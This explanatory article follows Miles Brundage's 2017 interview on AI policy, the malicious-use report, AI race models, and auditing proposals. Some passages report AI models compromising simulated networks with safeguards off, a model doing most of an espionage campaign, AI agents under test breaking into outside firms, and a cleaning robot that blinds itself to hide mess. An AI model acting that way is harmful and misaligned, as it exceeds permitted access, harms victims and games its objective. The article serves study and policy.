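# Miles Brundage's 2017 80,000 Hours interview on the need for AI strategists and policy experts

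## The interview and the field it described

The charity 80,000 Hours, which researches how people can do the most good with their careers, released the first episode of its podcast in June 2017. It was a 55-minute interview about AI policy, a young field that deals with how governments, companies and other bodies should handle artificial intelligence. Robert Wiblin, then the charity's director of research, interviewed Miles Brundage, a research fellow at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The charity posted the transcript on 6 June as Wiblin's *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (2017), though podcast feeds give 5 June. The two had spoken somewhat earlier, since Wiblin refers in the interview to a "forthcoming" career guide, and Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017) came out that same week.

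The phrase "desperate need" in the title came from 80,000 Hours. Near the end of the interview, Wiblin asked whether people should work on AI directly or on broader improvements, such as better government or forecasting. Brundage admitted to "a slight bias towards thinking that direct work needs more attention". He told listeners to treat even that with caution, because he wanted more people to help with the problems he was working on.

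Brundage had worked on energy policy in Washington and moved gradually into AI policy because it seemed more neglected and, he thought, could have a very large impact. Along the way he wrote *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. He wrote the review at Arizona State University, where he was still finishing a doctorate when he spoke to Wiblin. He had only recently started at Oxford, and he described his interests as methods for thinking rigorously about uncertain futures, the openness of AI research, and "bad actors", the subject of a workshop he had just held. He did not claim to forecast, but he thought that knowing what is technologically possible is often enough to show which risks a society should prepare for, even when nobody can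 say when they will arrive.

Brundage's employer at the time, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom had founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. According to FHI's own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. In a public statement reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Oxford called the decision difficult and acknowledged the institute's contribution to its subject.

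### What the field covered, and why it seemed urgent

In the guide, Brundage defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". He chose "societal" over "governmental" because companies and other organisations also make decisions that amount to policy. He used "AI strategy" for the part of this work that addresses the largest questions, such as whether a few actors or many should hold advanced AI, and which research problems deserve priority. AI safety is technical research that aims to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, without unintended harm.

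The guide also splits AI policy by time horizon. Short-term policy covers issues societies already face, such as liability for driverless cars, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance. Long-term policy covers issues that arise only with much more advanced AI, or become far more serious with it, such as geopolitical instability over systems that match or exceed human intelligence. Brundage conceded that the distinction "is not very solid". Supposedly long-term problems may come early if people overestimate how long advanced AI will take, and the worst economic effects may come after the safety problems. In the interview he said he preferred issues that span both horizons, such as security, where researchers had already built programs that hack and defend computers automatically. He did not know whether later dangers would extend present ones or differ in kind.

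The split, though shaky, mostly served to show where people were missing. In the guide, Brundage and the 80,000 Hours team estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt specifically with highly capable future systems. They published no count behind the estimate, so it supports "a small minority" and little more. Funding figures point the same way. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that spending on AI safety roughly doubled in 2015, to $3.3 million, while budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20% in 2016. This comparison is also loose, because the figures cover different years and high salaries at companies such as Google DeepMind inflate technical spending.

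Neglect alone would not make a problem urgent, and the guide gives separate reasons for hurry:

- Solutions could take a long time to put into practice.
- Some questions are easier to settle while AI is less advanced and fewer people have fixed views or interests to defend.
- Nobody knows when particular capabilities will arrive, and sudden advances are possible.

Slow implementation and uncertain timing make each other worse. Suppose an international inspection scheme takes ten years to negotiate, and the systems it would cover could be five years away or thirty. A government that waits for clear signs before starting may well be too late. The point about fixed interests holds even for someone confident about the timing, since a rule that burdens nobody today may face well-funded opposition once an industry depends on what the rule would forbid.

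The US government had reached nearly the opposite conclusion eight months before. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council's technology committee judged that concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades off. It also argued that the right policies for the near and medium term are almost exactly the same whether or not the fears are justified. Those policies were to address the security, privacy and safety risks already visible and fund some research on the long-term ones, which the committee expected would also build the capacity to handle worse risks.

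Brundage thought the report the best written of the government documents on AI, but told readers of the guide to examine that claim critically. The claim depends on whether any useful step is worth taking early only because of advanced AI. If early agreements between rival developers are such a step, the committee's equivalence fails, because driverless cars and loan decisions don't call for them. If the field could not yet offer governments such a step in usable detail in 2017, the committee's position was hard to fault in practice.

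### Principles without proposals

The field could offer the 23 statements in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The organisers published them when AI researchers and others met at Asilomar in California in January 2017, for the sequel to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Brundage valued the principles as a consensus on what to want and what to avoid. He singled out the statements on arms races and the one on "capability caution", which advises against assuming an upper limit on what AI will be able to do.

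Two principles on the list concern racing. One is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided, and the other is that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The second is closer to Brundage's main concern, that developers would skimp on safety for fear of losing a lead. He also cited "Racing to the Precipice", a formal model of that situation by colleagues at Oxford. Neither principle specifies who should do what. When Wiblin asked whether people would follow through, Brundage answered that there was "somewhat of a gap" between the abstract principles and the steps a person could take, and he could not say what any individual might do to stop an arms race.

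The most ambitious academic contribution came from his own institute. In *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked what a good policy for such machines would have to look like. They identified how a transition to superintelligence would differ from ordinary political circumstances, then derived "desiderata", considerations that deserve extra weight because of those differences.

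*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), a later version of the paper, makes the method explicit. Suppose a political outlook now gives some goal, such as economic equality, emphasis X, and let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The aim is to find a function f such that a person with that outlook should, in those circumstances, give the goal emphasis f<sub>Y</sub>(X). For example, f might add a fixed amount to everyone's X, so that people who disagree about how much equality matters could still agree on the direction of change. This works only if f follows some pattern across outlooks. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn concede that if every ideology needed its own answer, f would just be a lookup table.

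They do find patterns, for instance that avoiding catastrophic failures of coordination deserves more weight than usual from almost any standpoint, but they don't propose a policy. Both abstracts end with an acknowledgment that concrete options will need further work. This supports Brundage's remark that the three "would be the first to admit" that the field was still at the stage of high-level principles. He himself said it had nothing "super actionable".

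The institutions were about as undeveloped as the ideas. Brundage praised the White House report as an example of how a government can convene a discussion. He recalled four workshops behind it, though the officials who signed its covering letter counted five. But by mid-2017 the new administration had not nominated anyone to direct the office that had run those workshops, and he saw "not a lot of institution building in governments". Congress had a caucus on AI, which Representative John Delaney had relaunched on 24 May; the press release, *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, lists seven members. Newcomers had no standard text, only a long syllabus by Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the desiderata paper. Some of the newest thinking was in shared documents that outsiders could not see.

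### The analogy with AI safety

Brundage was nonetheless optimistic because he saw a parallel with AI safety. He told Wiblin that AI policy in 2017 was "a bit analogous to where AI safety was a few years ago", and he returned to the comparison several times.

AI safety began as a vague worry. *Superintelligence* then stated the problem and helped give people a vocabulary for describing a solution, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell lent the subject legitimacy through talks and newspaper articles. Researchers next broke the problem into pieces that others could work on, and jobs followed. Brundage recalled that around 2014 some graduate students had stayed away because they doubted there would be jobs in AI safety. By 2017 universities were advertising postdoctoral posts and the leading laboratories were hiring. He thought AI policy now had "a decent understanding of what the problem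 is" and could make a similar transition "over the next few years", from desiderata to specific proposals and formal models. He expected jobs to follow there too.

The middle step takes the most work, as Brundage's example shows. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set aside extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought led to needlessly speculative discussion. They wrote about accidents in machine learning and sorted them by what had gone wrong in the design. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective, or the right one that is impractical to check often, or the system may do damage while it is still learning or when it meets conditions unlike those of its training. They identified five research problems, proposed experiments for each, and illustrated them all with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a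 vase because that lets it clean faster, or switch off its own vision so that it no longer detects any mess.

In the vase example, a designer cannot list in advance everything the robot should leave alone, but could penalise any difference between the room's current state and its starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot trained this way would resist all change, including changes that other people make. A better penalty compares the room with what it would have been had the robot done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing can be harmful if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Nobody had solved the problem in 2016, but a graduate student could read those pages, think of a third penalty and test it.

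AI policy resembled AI safety research in some ways. Both fields started with questions that hardly anyone could state precisely, and many of the same people and organisations worked on both. Brundage also rejected the idea that safety research was rigorous and policy was soft. He said that safety research had been fuzzy too, and that policy would become more technical "to some extent", though it would always involve some relationship building and qualitative analysis.

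The comparison is weaker at the step that mattered most. Machine learning already had methods and a literature on robustness and safe exploration that a research agenda could draw on, but strategy had no equivalent. Three months after the interview, Brundage's colleague Flynn (2017) was much less optimistic. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, he described the field as "bottlenecked by entangled and under-defined research questions" that were extremely difficult to resolve, and as short of institutions able to absorb new researchers. If he was right, policy could not count on getting its own *Concrete Problems* in a few years, because separating the questions was the hard part and few people were good at it. Flynn has since marked the post as no longer endorsed, but it is still useful evidence of the field in 2017, since he had helped to write the paper on policy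 desiderata and knew how far the questions were from an answer.

Progress is also harder to see. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher at the institute, used the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* to discuss a mathematical model of how money and people produce solutions. Such models are easier to apply to technical research than to strategic work, whose effects may be vital but are hard to quantify. When researchers cannot tell which of their field's results are good, they will have more trouble training newcomers and persuading funders, both of which helped AI safety grow.

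Policy research also differs from technical safety research in who has to act. A researcher who finds a better penalty for the cleaning robot can show that it works by running it, but a proposal for cooperation between rival developers works only if the rivals accept it, and no white paper can make them do so. Brundage saw this problem, complaining in the interview that safety research was advancing while people paid less attention to "how do you actually incentivize people to act on the best practices". Yet the transition he hoped for, as he described it, goes no further than proposals, models and white papers, which researchers can produce by themselves. A published agenda was enough to start the work in AI safety, but an equivalent policy document would leave the larger task of getting governments and firms to agree to it.

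Policy also cannot wait and repeat the history of safety research a few years later, because progress in each affects how hard the other is. Brundage argued that developers will agree more readily to safety measures that are inexpensive and do not slow a system down. If developers can coordinate, they can adopt measures that reduce performance. If technical research fell short, the political problem would be harder, however good the policy research was.

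A failed experiment on side effects wastes some computing time, but the guide warns that policy work can do outright harm. In its example, someone who promotes the idea that machine intelligence gives a country an advantage over its rivals, and says too little about cooperation, could make an arms race more likely. Brundage had the same worry about governments. He wanted them to employ people who understood AI, but he was wary of rushing them into leading on the long-term questions, in case this strengthened the race he hoped to prevent.

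## Malicious use of AI: the 2017 workshop, the 2018 report and later evidence

When he spoke to Wiblin in 2017, Brundage was already writing a report on "bad actors" in fields such as hacking, automated fake news and drones. He expected "a steady increase in the floor of the skill level" as AI spread. Individuals with few resources would gain new abilities, and so would those with more computing power, money and data.

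Brundage could not yet say whom to worry about most, and was still thinking the question through for the report. The largest actors have the most skill and resources, but democratic governments answer to citizens and companies to their stakeholders, while a rogue individual answers to nobody. He named both states and terrorists as threats in the use of armed drones, and noted that Islamic State was already arming consumer models with little or no autonomy. He would not choose between companies and authoritarian states as the greater concern in mass surveillance.

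### The workshop and its report

The report came out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. The 36 listed participants included staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. On the first day they discussed possible attacks and then defences. A smaller group stayed for the second day and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable.

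Months of further research led to a report by 26 authors from 14 institutions (Cussins 2018, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*). *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al. 2018) loosely defined malicious use as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". It covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years. It included only cases in which someone deploys or compromises an AI system to harm someone else, which excluded indirect harms such as mass unemployment. It also excluded races in which developers cut corners on safety, which Brundage and his colleagues thought urgent but a separate problem.

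The five-year limit ended in early 2023, and Brundage and colleagues offered their scenarios as illustrations rather than definite forecasts. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore tests the scenarios' general direction better than their timing.

The 2018 report's argument starts from properties that AI systems share. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, its owner can run many copies, and it outperforms everyone at some tasks. It lets an attacker stay anonymous and far from the victim. It spreads easily because researchers publish their methods and code. It also has weaknesses of its own, such as misreading a stop sign after someone alters a few details.

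They inferred three changes from these properties. Existing threats expand because more people can carry out attacks, repeat them more often and target victims who were once not worth the effort. New threats appear, some because AI can do tasks that no human team could, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, and others because victims rely on AI that attackers can fool. The typical attack also becomes more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit a flaw in an AI system.

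Brundage and colleagues applied this to three domains, where the evidence in early 2018 was uneven. In digital security, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though 62% of people surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. In physical security, armed groups had used drones, but humans piloted them. In political security, simple bots were already spreading propaganda, and face-swapped "deepfake" videos began to circulate while they were writing the report.

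They made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on misuse.
- AI researchers should take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning that it can serve harmful ends as well as beneficial ones, and should alert the relevant people when they foresee harm.
- The field should borrow proven practices from computer security, such as "red teaming", in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems.
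- More kinds of people should join the discussion.

The first two recommendations respond to a worry from the workshop. Policymakers who don't understand the technology may write bad rules, and researchers, fearing such rules and a bad reputation, may avoid the subject, which leaves policymakers no better informed. All four recommendations concern who should talk to whom and with what attitude. Brundage and colleagues said they preferred to suggest areas for study rather than make specific proposals that might not work. The report therefore contained the research agenda Brundage had hoped for, but few of the concrete proposals he had told Wiblin were the next step.

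### Scale against effectiveness

Phishing is their clearest example of how automation changes an attack. In a phishing message, the attacker poses as someone trustworthy to trick the reader into giving up information or money. Generic messages go to huge numbers of people and rarely work. "Spear phishing", which uses details about one person, works better, but somebody skilled has to pick the victim, study their contacts and write something plausible. Attackers have therefore had to choose between reaching many people and sending messages that are more likely to work.

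Simple arithmetic explains the choice. Suppose a message costs c to prepare, succeeds with probability p and brings in V when it succeeds. Sending it is profitable only if V is greater than c/p. With invented figures, a handmade message that takes $200 of labour and works one time in 20 is profitable only if a successful attack brings in more than $4,000. If software produces an equally good message for $1, the threshold falls to $20, and a personal attack on almost anybody becomes profitable.

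The software does not need to match a human writer. If its messages worked only one time in 200, the threshold would be $200, still far below the original threshold. A statement on the University of Cambridge's launch page for the report made this point about AI in general, warning of capabilities that are "subhuman" but much more scalable than human labour. There was some evidence for phishing in particular from 2016, when researchers at the security firm ZeroFox showed that an automated system could write tweets tailored to a user's interests and get a high rate of clicks.

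However, the calculation holds only if p stays constant. Once everyone receives personal messages from strangers, people may grow warier and email companies will train filters on those messages, which raises the threshold again.

### The balance of attack and defence

The report's "Strategic Analysis" chapter covers how far defenders can counter malicious uses of AI in the medium term, which begins about five years out, when attackers and defenders both use AI widely but still need people. Brundage and his colleagues thought no confident prediction was possible, and looked for factors that would favor attackers or defenders.

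Attackers would become more dangerous if research stayed as open as it was in 2018. Defenders would have AI too, and the low cost of extra copies helps a spam filter as much as a spammer. The harder problem was who would get the defences. Governments and big companies have the most to lose and can pay for protection, so Brundage and colleagues thought the largest harms were the least likely. Small firms, poor states and individuals rely on whatever protection comes with the products they use, and people harmed by a data breach often can't fix the system that leaked. Their protection might come from technology giants, which would concentrate more data and power in those companies, or from regulation or non-profit developers.

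*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that defences would prevail where solutions are visible, need little new coordination and suit existing incentives. It also predicted that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking. This forecast is hard to fault because it fits almost any outcome, but its conditions are useful for checking against later events. The answer to Brundage's question about whom to fear also varied by domain. The team worried most about small groups with unusual aims in the physical domain and authoritarian states in the political one.

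### Limits on openness

The most disputed proposal was to reconsider how openly AI researchers publish, though it did not call for a ban. Brundage and colleagues asked whether authors in sensitive areas should assess the risks before publishing, whether some results should go only to trusted organisations, and whether companies could offer a capability through their own servers while keeping the underlying system private, which they called "central access".

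Many of the objections were already in the report, whose authors disagreed among themselves. Openness speeds up research and lets others check it. Secrecy may also be futile, since other groups often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks and a determined state could steal it. The reply was that openness comes in degrees. Rebuilding a system from a vague description takes far more skill than rebuilding it from code and a tutorial, so withholding those can stop weaker attackers even if it does not stop strong ones.

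Another fear was that companies would cite misuse to justify ordinary commercial secrecy. Brundage and colleagues answered that anyone who withheld results should explain why in public. Their answer to the danger of concentrated power was weaker. Some workshop participants considered it the biggest threat from AI, and centralising access to AI would add to it, but the report set it aside as a systemic problem outside its scope. The blog post *What’s missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018) opened with the mock warning that only a fool would criticise a document backed by so many august institutions.

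OpenAI ran the first prominent trial a year later, when Brundage worked there. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text, and released only a small version. Brundage discussed the decision that day in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. He said that researchers had withheld models and code before, but that OpenAI was new in doing so explicitly because of possible misuse, and in saying so to start a debate. He was concerned about the speed and quantity of the output as well as its quality, since GPT-2 could produce text far faster than any person, the same concern as in the phishing argument. His colleague Jack Clark compared the announcement to a manufacturer telling the press that its new lawn mower leaks a little oil.

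OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent master's graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published a replica. The lack of strong evidence could mean that caution worked, that the model was never very dangerous, or that misuse went undetected. The replica shows that withholding the model delayed even people with modest resources by only months.

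A team at the University of Washington took the opposite approach with Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and published the code for building it. They reasoned that defenders need to study what an attacker might use. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe traced this argument to computer security, where publishing a flaw lets its owner fix it. They doubted that it applies to AI, because a software company can patch a flaw in days, but there is no similar fix for people's readiness to believe well-written lies. This is a strong objection to the report's third recommendation, which is to use computer security as a model.

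In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) attributed the dispute to different beliefs about how harmful misuse is, whether withholding research prevents it, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming. GPT-2 provided a little evidence on whether withholding works and almost none on the other two questions.

OpenAI adopted central access for GPT-3 in 2020, and leading companies now mostly sell their best models this way. Other developers publish models for anyone to download. On cyber tasks, these models trail the leaders by less than the six to ten months that the UK's AI Security Institute measured in 2025. A developer can't cut off someone who misuses a downloaded model, so any limits must be built into the model.

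### Hacking: what models can do and what attackers have done

The best measurements of hacking ability come from tests in simulated networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The testers had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, and no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

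GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. This is the rising floor that Brundage described. But the testers had disabled the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer using the public version could do the same to a company with alert staff.

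The missing security team matters because evasion is the skill that has improved least. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nonetheless said before the release that it could not rule out "Critical" capability, a level it defines by attacks on hardened targets.

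Defenders can use the same tools. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that in October 2026 security researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and that OpenAI said AI had found them before attackers did. Brundage and colleagues had described this kind of early discovery as an easy gain for defence. But Alspach (2026) wrote in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that details leaked before the planned disclosure, and Arghire (2026) wrote in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that security companies saw attempted attacks before the fixes came out.

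The first reports of attempted attacks did not establish who was behind them or how many organisations had fallen victim. The flaws still illustrate the problem of unequal protection described in the 2018 report, because a fix helps only those who install it, and small organisations may have nobody to do that.

AI has done much of the work in some recorded attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and estimated that the model had carried out 80% to 90% of it. If Anthropic's own judgements are right, automation replaced skilled labour, as the 2018 report expected, but the attacker was a state that already had plenty of skilled labour.

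In 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside firms. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites these incidents in proposing a new corporate offence. No malicious human was behind them, so they fall outside the 2018 report's definition of malicious use.

### Drones and political persuasion

The evidence on drones comes mainly from war. Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. A drone that steers itself can keep going when jamming cuts off its pilot, an advantage the 2018 report predicted. But these rates come from armies with factories, engineers and a great deal of practice. They are weak evidence that individuals or small groups could launch many autonomous drones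 at once, which was a particular concern in the report.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Personalisation made little difference to persuasion, although Brundage and colleagues had expected AI to help propagandists fit each message to its reader. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%, mostly because the models made more factual claims. These methods also made the models less accurate.

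This supports the report's view that people are hard to defend, because a filter for personalised messages would miss most of the effect. It does not show harm to any election. The participants had agreed to talk politics with a machine, and a propagandist would first have to get voters to do the same.

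## Getting rival developers to keep to safety measures

When Wiblin asked which questions in AI policy mattered most, Brundage called coordination on AI safety "particularly important, particularly over the long term". Even if researchers found good safety methods, a developer racing against rivals might add hardware, data and sensors to a system before anyone understood how the result would behave. Nobody knew how much safety measures would reduce performance, and he thought the trade-off might be significant.

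### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from his own institute, was the formal work he cited. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, with the project succeeding with probability s and otherwise ending in disaster.

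A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

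s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader can stay ahead with safety of Δ/e, or with total safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1 while everyone's skill stays the same, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The runner-up minds losing more, so it will take more risk, and the leader has to do the same to stay ahead.

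Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. They thought the second case was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
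|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, as it is throughout the model, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would win the race or only endanger a project that was going to win anyway. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own position (private knowledge) or everyone's (public knowledge) depends on the model's parameters. Public knowledge is the most dangerous in the left-hand column, where skill matters a good deal and the teams are bitter rivals. Private knowledge is worse in the right-hand column, where a team gains a lot by taking risks and enmity is lower.

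More competitors also usually increase the risk of disaster. With e = 1, µ = 2 and no information, two teams take no risks, but five teams face a 60% chance of disaster. An exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

Brundage told Wiblin that there were reasons for more optimism than the paper offered, because it covered "only a certain set of assumptions, as with any model". He did not say which assumptions he doubted, but several are easy to question. The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that every team dislikes every other equally, and that each unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit. That last assumption rules out safety methods that sacrifice little capability, and Brundage placed much of his hope in these.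 The model also gives teams no way to check on each other or make binding promises, although Armstrong and colleagues suggested that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous outcome. The model is therefore useful for showing what makes a race more or less dangerous, but its percentages are no guide to the real chance of a disaster.

The model also helps with an objection Wiblin raised later in the interview, that drawing attention to the problem could reinforce the race. In the model, talk of a race could do this by raising enmity or by convincing a leading developer that its rivals are closer than they are. Brundage called the worry reasonable, but he answered a different concern Wiblin had mentioned, that alarmism could discredit the subject. He added that staying silent has risks too. He did not explain how to warn people about a race without encouraging one, and the model offers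 no easy solution. Secrecy about capabilities can reduce the danger, but Armstrong and colleagues noted that it can also hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

### Access in return for monitoring

Brundage wanted an "incentive compatible" arrangement, meaning one that each party would have its own reasons to keep to. He thought it unrealistic to ask companies or countries to act entirely against their interests, since they might have good reasons to build these systems, including self-defence. His example was an arrangement among developers in which anyone who wanted "the latest breakthroughs or the latest computing power" would have to accept safety monitoring and follow certain best practices. This would give developers who wanted to stay at the cutting edge a selfish reason to join. He said he had not fully worked the example out.

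The race model has no such arrangement, but one is easy to add. Suppose a team caught cutting corners loses access worth an amount a in capability. A runner-up that tries to undercut the leader then has to make up the lead, Δ, plus a, so the leader can maintain a safety level of (Δ + a)/e, where e is enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, a penalty of 0.2 would double the leader's safety, from 0.2 to 0.4.

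The addition also shows the idea's weaknesses. There is no penalty if nobody notices the corner-cutting, so the idea depends on monitoring. The penalty is small for a company that makes its own breakthroughs and owns its own computers, as the leading companies do. And an organization has to control the access and be willing to withhold it from a member that may be a valuable customer or an ally.

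Brundage was wary of governments taking the lead, and thought people working on long-term policy should develop a more positive proposal that went beyond the US government speeding up American AI. He could imagine a small number of leading companies, non-profits and countries agreeing to be careful "in the later stages of development", with time for "mutual vetting of safety procedures". He was not suggesting that society postpone AI for a long period.

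A late pause burdens developers less than a long one, but it comes when they have the most to gain from being first. They would also have to agree on what counts as late. The plan depended on there being few developers, and Brundage thought the world was fortunate that computing power and talent were concentrated in a small number of organisations. He saw "pretty much no chance" that some random person would outcompete everyone by surprise.

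### From cooperation to auditing

Brundage returned to the problem in much of his later work. In 2019, while he was at OpenAI, he wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* with his colleague Amanda Askell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They treated safety as a collective action problem, in which each company may do better by cutting corners even though all of them would prefer that nobody did. Cooperation becomes more likely, they argued, when:

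- developers trust each other;
- they share the gains from cooperating;
- a company that cooperates alone loses little;
- a company that cheats gains little;
- everyone suffers if all of them cheat.

The access idea addresses the fourth condition, since a company that cheats loses something valuable. The paper also partly answers Wiblin's objection. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended correcting mistaken beliefs about how hard cooperation is, because a company that expects its rivals to cheat has more reason to cheat first.

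*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which Brundage and a large group of co-authors published in 2020, examined how developers could make claims that outsiders can verify, since it is hard to build trust on promises that nobody can check. Its ten recommendations included third-party auditing, sharing information about accidents, and better ways to measure how much computing power a project uses. Much of this covered the monitoring half of the 2017 sketch in more detail.

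*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Brundage also co-authored, took up the other half. Advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Inspectors can detect and count large collections of them, and suppliers can refuse to sell them, so whoever controls the supply has something to offer or withhold. An algorithmic breakthrough is much harder to control because it can spread through a paper or an employee who knows it. Computing power was therefore the more practical of the two rewards Brundage had named to Wiblin. The 2024 paper also warned that control over chips could threaten privacy and concentrate power, so a scheme built on it would need limits.

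After leaving OpenAI, Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on outside checks of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out how these checks should work. It defines "frontier" AI as general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

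The audit would cover the company as a whole as well as its products. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without going on sale, for example when a company uses it internally, and that testing one component may mislead auditors about the system around it. Audits also go out of date quickly, so they propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change.

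They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an outsider can place in the result:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a fuller assessment of risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
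- **AAL-3** reduces further what auditors have to take for granted. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either, and the proposal calls for research and trial audits to make both of the top levels possible.

In 2017, Brundage imagined developers accepting monitoring in exchange for breakthroughs or computing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* relies more on buyers and insurers. Governments would write audits into their purchasing rules and require their AI suppliers to have explicit insurance against AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to want reliable information. Rivals would not need to set up a club and share their best work. But the incentive is weaker for a company that does not need government contracts, or that values being first more than winning them.

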